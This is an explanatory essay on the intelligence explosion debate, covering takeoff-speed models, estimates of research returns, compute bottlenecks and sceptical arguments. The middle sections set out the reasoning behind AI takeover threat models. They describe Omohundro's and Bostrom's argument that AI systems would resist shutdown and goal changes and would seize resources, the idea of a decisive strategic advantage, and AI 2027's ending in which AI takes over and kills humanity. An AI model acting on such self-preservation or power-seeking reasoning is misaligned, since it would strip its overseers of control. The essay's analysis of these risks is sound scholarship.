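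Much of the difference between people and chimpanzees may also come from language and writing, which let people build on each other's discoveries. A species can gain this ability only once. Yudkowsky replied that people may have barely gained it, because they cannot copy a complete skill from one brain to another as computers could. This is possible, but it can't be checked against the fossil record.

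He drew a similar argument from the history of science. Agriculture, science and computers had each helped people to make further discoveries, but nobody could use those discoveries to build a larger or faster human brain. An AI system could improve itself in this way, so he expected its progress to be much faster. This difference between people and machines is real, but it has no precedent, so there is no historical evidence of how large its effect would be.

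Some of the data Yudkowsky listed was evidence against an intelligence explosion. In computer chess, each doubling of computing power adds roughly the same number of rating points, so equal gains require more and more computing power. But chess programs had recently improved faster than the hardware they ran on. Yudkowsky accepted that his model made "only vague qualitative predictions" and presented the size of the returns as an open problem.

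### Bostrom's formula

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, reduced the question of speed to a single formula. Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, wrote:

rate of growth in intelligence = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is the system's resistance to improvement. At first nearly all the effort comes from people. After a point called "crossover", most of it comes from the system itself, so each gain in intelligence noticeably increases the effort that goes into the next one.

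In Bostrom's example, a system doubles in ability every 18 months while people do the work of improving it. He measures time from the crossover, when the system contributes as much to its own improvement as people do, and assumes that recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, halves each time ability doubles. The table compares his result with the results of two other assumptions from the same starting point.

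| When ability doubles, recalcitrance | Time to the next doubling | Time to a thousandfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| Halves | 7.5 months | Just under 18 months |
| Stays the same | 10.5 months | About 13½ years |
| Doubles | 15.4 months | About 2,150 years |

The next doubling takes about twice as long in the last row as in the first, but a thousandfold gain takes more than a thousand times as long. In all three cases the machine works on itself with all its ability. Benthall (2017), in *Don't Fear the Reaper*, derived the general pattern. Constant recalcitrance gives exponential growth, but if recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, growth is roughly linear and there is no explosion. Bostrom had considered rising recalcitrance, though Benthall wrote that he had overlooked it. Bostrom argued that a fast takeoff was still possible if the increase was moderate and effort grew quickly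 enough.

Bostrom's conclusion therefore depends on his reasons for expecting low recalcitrance. When a program first reaches human level, he suggested, its owners may be able to buy far more computing power for it, and it could quickly absorb the contents of the internet. The online reading group *Superintelligence 6* made the good objection that a project would probably have used such easy gains before reaching human level. Large language models support this objection, since developers train them on much of the public internet from the beginning.

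The reading group's notes also show how far an ordinary company can be from crossover. If Google made its search engine 10% faster to use, its employees might save 0.05% of their working time, so the next improvement would arrive only very slightly sooner.

Bostrom concluded that a takeoff would more likely take minutes to a few years than decades, but he did not rule out a slow one. In *Davis on AI capability and motivation*, Yudkowsky's institute, by then renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), replied to a critical review by the computer scientist Ernest Davis. The reply stresses that Bostrom offered his equations only as illustrations. The equations clarify the disagreement over takeoff speed but are not evidence for a particular speed.

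### From speed to power

A fast takeoff could give one project what Bostrom called a "decisive strategic advantage", enough of a lead to dominate the world. He compared how long a takeoff might last with the gaps between rival countries in six twentieth-century technology races, including the races for nuclear weapons and satellites. The follower was between one month and five years behind. If a takeoff lasted days, the leader would probably finish before anyone else had started, but if it lasted decades, several projects would go through it at the same time.

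These figures are real data about who would be ahead, but not about whether the leader could overcome everyone else. The United States had nuclear weapons four years before the Soviet Union and did not take over the world. But Bostrom argued that an AI system would have advantages that governments lack, such as parts that never disagree or leak secrets.

Speed of thought might be another advantage. MIRI calculates that AI scientists who thought a million times faster than people could do about 115 years of intellectual work in an hour. But it acknowledges that they might still have to wait for someone to build a particle accelerator. Such a machine's power would therefore depend on how much it could achieve by thought alone.

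### Why a machine might have dangerous goals

Vinge had left open why a machine would resist its makers. Two claims about goals supplied an answer that doesn't require the machine to be cruel or resentful.

In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) gave the name "orthogonality thesis" to the idea that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. Bostrom used "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. A machine could be extremely intelligent in this sense and care only about counting the grains of sand on a beach.

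Yudkowsky supported the thesis by describing how such a machine could be built. He imagined a program that could accurately predict how many paperclips would result from each available action. Connecting it to a device that always carries out the action with the highest number would create a capable agent whose only goal is to make paperclips. If it understood human morality, it would use that knowledge to make more paperclips. Davis had objected that a machine able to understand morality should be easy to make moral. MIRI replied that a person can understand a stranger's motives without adopting them.

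The recipe is a strong argument that such a machine is possible, which is all Bostrom claimed. It does not show that companies are likely to build one. Yudkowsky added that it might be hard to give a machine good goals because human values are complicated. People care about happiness, freedom, justice and much else, and he thought no short instruction could capture them all. This extends Wiener's warning about giving a machine the wrong purpose.

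The other claim is that very different goals lead to some of the same behaviour. The American computer scientist Steve Omohundro developed this claim while studying self-improvement. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he argued that self-improving systems would develop "drives" towards efficiency, self-preservation, gathering resources and creativity. In *The basic AI drives* (2008), he added that almost all such systems would protect their goals from change.

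Omohundro explained his reasoning in a March 2008 talk, published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). A robot that prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles for ever, spending money on each trip without ending up anywhere it likes better. A robot able to redesign itself has a reason to remove such flaws. He concluded that it would come to behave as if it were maximising a single score.

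Omohundro then applied this to a robot whose goal is to win at chess. It would win no more games if someone switched it off, and fewer if someone changed its goal, so it tries to prevent both. More computers and energy would help it win, so it tries to get them, even at other people's expense. Improving itself would also help, so he argued that almost any machine would try to improve itself.

Bostrom generalised this as the instrumental convergence thesis, which says that some aims are useful for achieving almost any final goal. He also listed exceptions, such as when an agent changes its goals so that others can trust it to keep a bargain. The argument for self-preservation applies only if the goal extends into the future. A chess robot whose goal is to win tonight's game has little reason to avoid being switched off tomorrow.

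Omohundro and Bostrom described an agent that consistently pursues a long-term goal and understands its situation. They had good reasons to expect such an agent to resist interference, but no experiments showing that programmers would build one or that training would produce one.

### The case for each new assumption

Together these writers completed the modern threat model by adding detailed claims about speed, goals and power. They supported each of them in a different way:

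| Assumption | Argument | Analogy | Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | Each gain increases the effort behind the next | Human thought is much faster than natural selection | Human evolution, computing trends and chess, but no self-improving AI |
| Goal | Intelligence does not determine goals, and most goals favour survival and resources | A person can understand a stranger's motives without sharing them | None from AI systems |
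| Power | A faster or better thinker can find ways around human safeguards | A prisoner can outwit much slower masters | Gaps between countries in weapons and space races |

The argument about goals does not depend on an intelligence explosion. A machine that had stopped improving could still resist being switched off, although people would have more time to respond. The argument about power depends heavily on speed, because a slow takeoff would give rivals time to catch up and people time to notice mistakes.

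## The modern version: AI systems that automate AI research

Yudkowsky's seed AI was a single program that rewrote its own source code. Today's leading AI systems could gain little that way, because most of their ability comes from training, which adjusts billions of numbers in a neural network until it performs well, rather than from code that people wrote. Nobody knows how to make a network much more capable by editing those numbers by hand. Developers instead build better systems by improving the training methods and data and using more computing power, and they find out what works by running experiments.

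Between about 2017 and 2026, the claim changed to fit this way of working. In the newer version, many AI workers take over an AI company's research and train their own successors.

| | Seed AI | Automated AI research |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The program's source code | Training methods, data and the tools around the model |
| Who does the work | One program | Many copies of AI models, at first alongside people |
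| How a successor appears | The program rewrites itself | The workers train a new model |
| What limits the speed | Mainly the program's insight | Labour, computing power, experiments and training time |
| Expected pace | Possibly hours or days | Usually months or years |

Economists supplied the framework, which treats research as a production process with labour and equipment as inputs and better technology as the output. In 2017 Philippe Aghion and colleagues modelled an economy in which AI takes over more and more tasks, including the search for new ideas. Solomonoff had built a similar model in 1985, but his artificial researchers made computers cheaper, while those in the newer models mostly improve software.

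The modern version involves many copies of an AI system instead of a single machine, because training a large model takes far more computing power than running it. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated that a company able to train one of the most capable models could then run hundreds of thousands of copies, and expected this to rise to many millions within a few years. But the number of copies can overstate how much work they do. If an AI system needs thousands of seconds to do what a human expert does in one, ten million copies do the work of only a few thousand people.

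Eth and Davidson described ordinary improvements in software feeding back into research, also without assuming a sudden leap in ability. They asked whether progress would then speed up or slow down.

### The research-automation model

Eth and Davidson supposed that AI could do every task in AI research and that the amount of hardware stayed fixed from then on. If progress still kept accelerating, they would call it a software intelligence explosion. They use "software" to mean everything except the hardware, including training data.

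In the simplest example, one AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If the next doubling requires six papers and the one after that eighteen, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. Progress slows even though the number of researchers keeps growing.

If the later doublings take only 3 and 4.5 papers, they last 1.5 months and just over one month. If the pattern continued, infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Research gets harder in both examples, but in this one the workforce grows faster than the difficulty.

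With r standing for the returns to research, the model assumes that:

software efficiency is proportional to (total research effort)ʳ

Total effort includes all the work ever done in the field. Each time it doubles, the next doubling requires twice as much work, but the software has become 2ʳ times as efficient, so the same hardware can run 2ʳ times as many AI researchers. The next doubling therefore takes 2 ÷ 2ʳ, or 2¹⁻ʳ, times as long as the last.

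The table applies this rule to several values of r. The last column assumes that the first doubling of software efficiency takes a month, a figure Eth and Davidson use for illustration.

| r | Time for each doubling of effort, compared with the last | Time for each doubling of software efficiency, compared with the last | Software efficiency after a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.41 times as long | Twice as long | 13 times the starting level |
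| 0.7 | 1.23 times as long | 1.35 times as long | About 46 times |
| 1 | The same | The same | 4,096 times |
| 2 | Half as long | 0.71 times as long | Infinite after 3.4 months |
| 3 | A quarter as long | 0.63 times as long | Infinite after 2.7 months |

Software progress can be fast even if it eventually slows down. Eth and Davidson guess that the capacity of leading AI systems now grows about 64-fold a year from better software and more hardware combined. If r is 0.7, software improvements alone would come close to that rate for a year, without any new chips.

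The basic model makes many simplifications:

- AI does all the research, so no task has to wait for a person.
- Hardware stays fixed, although companies would probably keep buying more.
- All AI researchers are equally good, and any gain in quality counts as a gain in numbers.
- Ten researchers working for one month achieve as much as one working for ten months.
- Running more experiments does not require more computing power.
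- A new system is ready as soon as someone has designed it, without a training run.
- Progress is smooth and r never changes, although r must fall to zero as software approaches the limits of the hardware.
- Nobody decides to slow the process down.

The assumption of fixed hardware makes the model understate progress, while the assumptions of free experiments, instant training and perfect teamwork make it overstate progress. The effect of treating better AI workers as if they were more workers is less clear. Ord says that such models describe an explosion of labour, and regards them as a lower limit because AI workers could also become more intelligent. But *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) notes that even infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would arguably change little.

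### Estimates of r

The simplest way to estimate r is to divide the growth rate of the technology by the growth rate of the research effort behind it. If efficiency doubles three times while research effort doubles twice, r is 1.5. *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) recommends this method only for rough estimates and develops statistical methods that allow for random variation and sudden jumps.

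Nicholas Bloom and colleagues used a version of the simple method in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) and found that it took more and more researchers to sustain Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. This confirms that ideas became harder to find, but it does not show that r was below 1. Eth and Davidson report an earlier estimate by Davidson that r for computing hardware has been about 7. That may be too high, because the estimate counts savings from mass production as gains from research. If r is 7, each doubling takes only about 10% more research than the last.

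Erdil and colleagues studied software progress in several fields. In chess, they measured how much less computing power the program Stockfish needed to play equally well as it improved between 2013 and 2024. In computer vision, they compared gains in training efficiency with the number of people publishing in the field. Ho and Whitfill applied the same approach to language models, using the number of published papers to represent research effort.

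*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) focused on the computing power needed to run a model, since this determines how many AI researchers a given amount of hardware can support. Its central figures imply that efficiency grows about 2.5-fold a year and research staff about 2.4-fold. That is 1.33 doublings a year against 1.24, so r, the ratio of the two, is 1.07.

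| Field | Central estimate of r | Range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | 0.25 to 3.10 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.82 to 2.42 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Learning by trial and error (data needed) | 1.6 | 0.46 to 3.67 | Erdil and colleagues |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 | 1.28 to 6.90 | Erdil and colleagues |
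| Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Language models, mainly running costs | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 | Tadepalli |

The ranges for chess and running costs are 95% intervals, and the others are 90% intervals. Most of the central estimates are above 1, but six of the eight ranges include values below 1. The result for language models also depends on how researchers measure effort. When Ho and Whitfill measured effort by OpenAI's growth in staff and computing power instead of by papers, their figures implied an r of about 0.96.

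Counting papers misses ideas from other fields, such as residual connections, a design feature that modern language models rely on and that owes much to computer vision. Counting only company staff leaves out university researchers, whose numbers have probably grown more slowly, so an estimate that included them would be higher. More fundamentally, Erdil and colleagues found that in many cases no available measure of research effort predicted progress significantly better than assuming that effort made no difference.

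Eth and Davidson started from estimates like these and raised them to allow for new capabilities and for improvements made after the main stage of training. Their best guess was that r is currently between about 1 and 4. They then lowered it to between 0.5 and 2, because all the data come from a time when computing power was growing. These adjustments rest on judgement. They put the probability of a software intelligence explosion at 30% to 60%, assuming that hardware stayed fixed and people did not prevent it.

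In Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), Davidson and Houlden estimated about a 60% chance that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year.

### When AI can do only part of the research

Tadepalli objects that the standard model implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli's model therefore separates efficiency, meaning how much work AI does with a given amount of computing power, from capability, meaning the share of research tasks it can do at all.

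An intelligence explosion requires the returns to research to exceed 1 for both efficiency and capability. If AI needs less computing power for each task but cannot take on new tasks, the people doing the remaining tasks limit overall progress. If it takes on new tasks but becomes no more efficient, the same computing power must be divided among more tasks.

Tadepalli estimated capability using tests by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR measures the length of the tasks that a model can complete with a 50% success rate, where length is the time a skilled person needs. Tadepalli used the spread of task lengths in METR's tests to calculate that each doubling of this length lets AI take over about 60% of the research work that only people could do before. The estimated returns are 3.45 for capability, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22, compared with 1.07 for efficiency.

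Tadepalli then drew 200,000 combinations of values from the plausible ranges, and both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. Tadepalli warns that this 49% is not the probability of an explosion. The more reliable result is that efficiency had the lower return in 80% of combinations, so it is the more likely obstacle. The estimate for capability assumes that METR's tasks have the same mix of lengths as an AI laboratory's work, which nobody has shown.

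In this model, the share of work done by people can keep shrinking without ever reaching zero, so it doesn't assume that AI systems do all the research. But it leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments.

### The dispute over computing power

If a company's AI workforce grew a thousandfold while its hardware stayed the same, each worker would have a thousandth as much computing power for experiments. Whether this would stop the loop depends on how well extra thinking can replace extra experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If σ is 2 and computing becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, companies use about 2% more computing power per employee.

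| Value of σ | What unlimited AI labour does on fixed hardware | What an explosion requires |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | Speeds up research without limit | r above 1 |
| Exactly 1 | Speeds up research without limit, but less effectively | r above 3, if computing takes two-thirds of research spending |
| Below 1 | Speeds up research only to a ceiling | Each improvement must make the next one easier to find, even without more researchers |

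*Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) calculates that if σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and cognitive labor, is about 0.83, an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would make software progress only about 30 times faster. This limit would prevent a lasting explosion, but a decade of progress at the earlier pace would still take only four months.

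Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They collected 27 yearly observations from 2014 to 2024, a period when computing became much cheaper relative to wages. They then examined how much the companies had increased their computing power per employee in response.

They got opposite answers depending on what they counted. When they counted raw computing power, σ was 2.58, so labour could readily replace it. They then counted how many experiments each company could run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments became more expensive as the models grew, even though computing became cheaper. On this measure σ was −0.10, which is impossible in theory but statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra AI researchers achieve nothing without more experiments.

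Neither estimate is secure. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing at most of the companies, so they assumed, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024, that it was always a third of the computing power used for training. This amounts to assuming that the number of large experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the estimate of −0.10 could therefore be badly wrong. The estimate of 2.58 fell to 0.89, slightly below the dividing line, when they calculated computing prices differently.

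Past changes in the industry give some reason to doubt that σ is low for raw computing power. Computing power per researcher has changed by orders of magnitude, and if computing power and researchers were poor substitutes, a shortage of one should already have nearly halted progress. This argument is weaker for large experiments, because their cost has risen along with model size.

The dispute is therefore about whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Eth and Davidson note that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth of its computing power. AI workers could also find errors before an experiment starts and stop it as soon as the result is clear. Better software would also reduce the computing power each experiment needs. However, each increase in computing power may have made new discoveries easy, and this would stop happening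 if hardware stayed fixed.

Ho and Whitfill examined the middle case, where σ is exactly 1. They estimated that computing accounts for about two-thirds of research spending, so increasing labour alone yields only a third of the usual return to research. This cuts their estimate for language models from 1.89 to 0.63, and all their other estimates also fall below 1.

Ho and Whitfill argue that better experiments would settle more than further analysis of the same data. A company could randomly assign computing budgets to researchers and compare their progress. It could also test whether methods discovered on small models still work on large ones, although few organisations have enough computing power to do this at full scale.

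### Training time

Even with enough hardware, AI workers would have to wait for their successors to finish training, which can take months for the largest models. Eth and Davidson suggest using part of each efficiency gain to shorten the next training run. If the first run takes two months and each later run takes 90% as long as the one before, infinitely many runs would fit into 20 months. At 75%, they would fit into eight months.

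This would stop working if rounds have a minimum length, as Ord expects. In August 2026 he showed how much such a minimum changes the results of the economists' equations, which treat progress as continuous. Suppose ability starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to its square. In a continuous model, it becomes infinite after one unit of time. If the same gains arrive in separate rounds of fixed length, ability goes from 1 to 2, 6, 42 and 1,806. It grows far faster than exponentially but is still finite after any number of rounds.

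Ord therefore expects growth to accelerate only while AI is shortening the rounds. After that, ability would grow exponentially, much faster than under human researchers, until it levelled off.

### Chips and industry

Broader versions of the claim also include growth in hardware. AI could design better chips for existing factories, or better machines for making chips. This would ease the shortage of computing power, and the high estimates of r for hardware suggest that the research would be productive. However, each round of improvement would take longer because factories take time to build.

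In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse extend the argument to technology in general. They expect rapid technological progress to lead to an "industrial explosion", in which industry expands faster and faster. This brings back the self-reproduction that Good had dropped, since machines and factories would produce more machines and factories.

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest a formula for the contribution of thinking and physical resources to research:

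research effort = (cognitive labour)⁰·⁷ × (physical labour and equipment)⁰·³

If cognitive labour rose a thousandfold and equipment stayed the same, research effort would rise about 126-fold. If both rose a thousandfold, research effort would too. The 126-fold figure comes from raising the increase in labour to the power of 0.7, an exponent based on labour's share of American research spending. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that cognitive labour is not the same as human labour.

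### AI 2027

The best-known story about automated AI research is *AI 2027*, which the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors published in April 2025. In it, a fictional American company automates its programming, then the rest of its research, and has superintelligent AI by the end of 2027. In one of the story's two endings, AI systems with aims of their own take over and kill humanity. In the other, the company slows down and people keep control.

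The forecast behind the story estimates how long people would take to get from one milestone to the next without AI, then divides that time by how much AI speeds up the work. If a step would take people five years and AI makes research ten times faster, it takes six months. Josephson (2025) notes in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that such a rapid takeoff may depend on a software intelligence explosion. If so, the dates in the story depend on the disputed values of r and σ.

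Forecasts also depend on how much AI speeds up research before it can do all of it. In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind the AI 2027 scenario, published a revised model that put the full automation of programming about three years later than its previous model. This was mainly because the group now expected smaller speed-ups from partly automated research. Companies can already try to measure these speed-ups.

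## The sceptics' case against an intelligence explosion

Samuel's 1960 reply to Wiener was about machines' goals, while most later sceptics have argued about growth. They accept that AI will keep improving, but doubt that each improvement will speed up the next enough, or that the gains will stay concentrated enough, to produce an explosion.

### Many small innovations or one leading project

The online debate of 2008, which Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, began with an imaginary company called UberTool. The company owns tools that help improve one another, and it plans to keep improving them in private until its costs are low enough for it to dominate most industries. Hanson asked what would convince an investor that the plan had even a tiny chance of working.

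Hanson had two reasons to doubt an intelligence explosion. Tools have always helped people make better tools, and bursts of mutual improvement usually end quickly. He counted at most three such bursts in history that had a large and lasting effect on world economic growth.

His second reason came from the career of Douglas Engelbart, the American engineer who came closest to trying the plan. In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help his team build better tools. By 1968 the team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing. But the tools did not make the team radically more productive, even at improving tools, and the team broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson concluded that good tools need "thousands of small insights" as well as a few key ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of builders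 and users.

This counts against the closure assumption, because outsiders supply a necessary part of each improvement. It also weakens the power assumption, because improvements that everyone shares do not put one project far ahead.

Yudkowsky replied that Engelbart's loop was too weak to be a fair test. He stressed what he called "recursivity", the speed at which a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. Engelbart's tools helped his team write and share documents but did not change their brains. Yudkowsky told Hanson's investor to look for evidence of an innovation much larger than farming, and to distrust a company that talked about discounted cash flows.

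Hanson also listed conditions that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead of the others. Yudkowsky accepted all of them and added some of his own, so the two men largely agreed on what to look for. Language models have since provided a case to compare with their list:

| Condition | Whose view it favours | Language models since 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Competitors can copy each other's ideas | Hanson's | Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and rivals adopted it |
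| Quality depends on many small choices | Hanson's | Better data has helped more than better designs |
| Early success brings more resources | Yudkowsky's | Two or three companies have moved ahead of the rest |
| Output quickly becomes input | Yudkowsky's | AI does a growing part of the research at the leading companies |

The evidence for the second row comes from *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. With Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, he compared public training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026. Improvements in data explained more of the progress than improvements in design, and came mainly from better ways of filtering text and generating artificial text. This looks like Hanson's steady accumulation of small improvements.

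Yet the industry has become more concentrated than Hanson's argument would suggest. Lambert (2026), in *Lossy self-improvement*, sees two or perhaps three companies forming an oligopoly, although he doubts that self-improvement will cause a fast takeoff. Patel (2026), a chip industry analyst, reports in the interview *Dylan Patel* that Anthropic and OpenAI are on course to control most of the world's usable computing power within a few years, because they earn more from it and can outbid everyone else. Yudkowsky expected one project to pull ahead through insight, but these companies have done so largely by spending more, and they still compete with each other.

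Fast local progress may not need recursion. In MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), Yudkowsky pointed out that Go programs had recently improved very quickly, although they were nothing like a seed AI. This example supports his belief in sudden jumps, but it also makes that belief less dependent on self-improvement.

Some defenders of a sudden jump now expect it to come from a kind of AI that does not exist yet. *Foom & Doom 1* argues that a fairly simple "core of intelligence" remains to be discovered, and cites the human brain as proof that this is possible. Whoever found it could build far more capable AI with much less computing power. Evidence from language models can neither refute nor support this prediction.

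### Intelligence and its surroundings

The French AI researcher François Chollet attacked the generality assumption in *The Impossibility of Intelligence Explosion* (2017). In his own summary, which Crivello reproduces in *Heroes on the Shoulders of Giants*, Chollet claims that there is no such thing as general intelligence and that a brain is one part of a larger system that includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. He thought that the environment, not the brain, currently limits what people can achieve. If so, a machine with a much better brain would soon meet the same limit.

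*The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) makes a related distinction between intelligence, an individual's mental capacity, and "techne", the ability to solve problems using things such as technology. People today can do far more than their distant ancestors, though human intelligence has changed little.

Chollet complained that believers in an explosion treat intelligence as a superpower. Yudkowsky answered that this was a good description of how a chimpanzee would see a human, and that the civilisation of 2017 would have looked magical to people in 1517. The chimpanzee comparison supports Yudkowsky, because chimpanzees cannot build a civilisation however long they live beside one, so brains clearly matter. But the comparison with 1517 supports Chollet, because people then had the same kind of brain as people in 2017 and lacked only the knowledge and equipment accumulated since.

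Chollet also relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, which implies that no search method beats any other when averaged over all possible problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson objected on his blog that this is a trivial fact about random problems, whereas real problems have patterns that an intelligent system can exploit.

Two years later Chollet proposed a measure of intelligence, which Thorstad describes as how efficiently a system acquires new skills over a given range of tasks, allowing for its prior knowledge and experience. A machine could improve enormously by this measure. An intelligence that covers most intellectual work would be general enough for Good's argument, even if no intelligence is completely general.

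A newer form of the objection concerns what AI companies choose to improve. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, observes that the industry once pursued general intelligence but now focuses on coding and AI research. He questions whether superintelligence in every field would follow soon after AI research is automated. Cindy Wu, one of the critics Patel answers, argues that much of the work is defining a measure of progress that a system can't satisfy by cheating.

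Patel replies that good measures already exist. One is how accurately a model predicts text it has not seen, which is also the skill that the main stage of training develops. Others could be how fast an AI system masters an unfamiliar video game, or whether a system that has read only texts written before 1700 can work out general relativity. He also argues that methods carry over easily to other tasks. Researchers designed the transformer for translation, but it also works for generating images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and these models are now useful in many fields.

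These examples are good evidence that training methods carry over from one field to another, but weaker evidence that a system's skills do, since each new field may still need its own data and practice. Patel himself says that GPT-6 can solve Millennium Prize problems, among the most famous in mathematics, but cannot edit his videos.

### Ideas that become harder to find

Good wrote that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" happen, but he didn't state his assumption that gains in intelligence would compound. Chalmers stated it in 2010 as the "proportionality thesis", which says that an increase in intelligence always leads to a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems.

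Chalmers also described three kinds of obstacle that could prevent an explosion. Structural obstacles, such as a ceiling on intelligence or diminishing returns, concern the threshold and compounding assumptions. Correlation obstacles concern generality, since a machine might become better at designing machines but not at much else. Manifestation obstacles would arise if the ability existed but people prevented its use, or a disaster or a shortage of resources got in the way.

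He defended the proportionality thesis only briefly, by comparing Turing with an average person. He suggested that the difference in their ability as designers was relatively small, yet Turing's work led to the computer while the average person's led to nothing important. A 10% gain in intelligence might therefore lead to a further gain of much more than 10%.

Thorstad has two objections to this. Turing worked at the beginning of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made, so his example is little evidence about later rounds of improvement. And many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was without being able to design a computer, so intelligence and skill at design differ. Both objections are sound, and they leave the proportionality thesis with almost no direct support.

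Thorstad's own case against rapid growth has five parts:

- A claim as extraordinary as this one requires extraordinary evidence.
- Good ideas become harder to find.
- A single bottleneck is enough to slow the whole process.
- Resources and the laws of physics set limits. The smallest transistors are already only about ten atoms across.
- Intelligence grows more slowly than the computing power behind it.

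For the second part he cites research in several fields. A billion dollars of spending, adjusted for inflation, produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s and less than one in the 2000s. The productivity of research on computer chips fell by a factor of eighteen between 1971 and 2014.

The figures for chips are less damaging to the compounding assumption than they look, as the high estimates of r for hardware suggest. At one doubling every two years, chips doubled about 21 times in that period, so an eighteen-fold fall means that each doubling took about 14 or 15% more research than the one before. If the researchers had been programs running on the chips, each doubling would also have doubled their number, and the next would have taken a little over half as long. The drug figures come from a field without this feedback loop, because new drugs do not add to the research effort.

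Thorstad supports the fifth part with a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling. In every case, computing power grew exponentially while performance improved linearly. The linear gains in chess and Go are partly due to the Elo scale, which is logarithmic, but this does not explain the slow gains in weather prediction or oil reservoir modelling.

Thorstad rejects the idea of a long period of growth that leaves machines as far above people as people are above mice. He allows that diminishing returns might do little to stop research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond current knowledge. His argument therefore does not rule out a short burst in which several years of progress happen in one.

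Patel answers the argument from diminishing returns by saying that many easy discoveries remain. His example in Patel (2026), *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, is the transformer. Researchers had identified its central mechanism, attention, before the transformer appeared in 2017, and his friend Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher, believes that someone could have invented the whole design two years earlier. Patel expects AI systems to find such combinations of known ideas quickly because they are persistent and know many fields. He adds that AI companies care whether a method works, not whether anyone understands it, which suits the current strengths of AI.

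This is a good reason to expect a burst of discoveries when large numbers of AI systems are first used in the research, but it is not evidence that the burst would continue. A backlog of missed combinations is an easy gain that runs out, and one invention that might have come two years sooner does not show how large the backlog is.

### Loops that have not run away

Many processes already reinforce themselves. Engineers use computers to design chips, and better chips run their design tools faster. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* gives this example and also cites biological evolution, in which a fitter species has a larger population and so produces more useful mutations. Neither process has run out of control. Smartphones improved and sold explosively from 2010 until about 2015, by which time most people who wanted one had one.

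In 2014 the American writer Ramez Naam argued similarly in two essays that large companies already combine many minds and machines, yet none has improved itself into a superintelligence. Yudkowsky's reply about Engelbart's team also applies to companies, which cannot improve their employees' brains. The companies' record is good evidence about partial loops, but an AI system that could do every step of the loop would be a new case.

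Naam's more original argument was mathematical, and it extends to the threshold assumption. Gwern quotes it at length in *Complexity no Bar to AI*. Suppose that the difficulty of designing a mind rises with the square of its intelligence. A machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could solve a design problem twice as hard. If the team's intelligence is 1, the machine could design a mind of intelligence √2, or about 1.4, which is only 70% of its own. By the same rule, however, the team could never have built the machine of intelligence 2 that the example starts with.

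A second essay used a more generous rule, in which a designer of intelligence 1 can build a machine of intelligence 2. The result then depends on whether each machine has to repeat its predecessor's work:

| Round | Each machine starts from nothing | Each machine builds on the last design |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 2 | 2.8 | 3.2 |
| 3 | 3.4 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 3.7 | 5.7 |
| 5 | 3.8 | 7.1 |
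| Later | Levels off at 4 | Rises by about 1.5 a round |

In the first column, a machine of intelligence 1 does four units of work, enough to design a machine of intelligence 2, since 2² = 4. That machine does eight units, enough to design one of intelligence √8, or about 2.8. In the second column, the work needed is only the difference between a machine's own level and the next. The difficulty is the same in both columns, but only the first series has an upper limit.

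Neither column shows an explosion, so Naam was right that difficulty of this kind can prevent one. But every machine in the table has the same hardware and the same time. Gwern objects that a capable system could acquire more computers. If the hardware grew in proportion to intelligence, the numbers in both columns would double every round.

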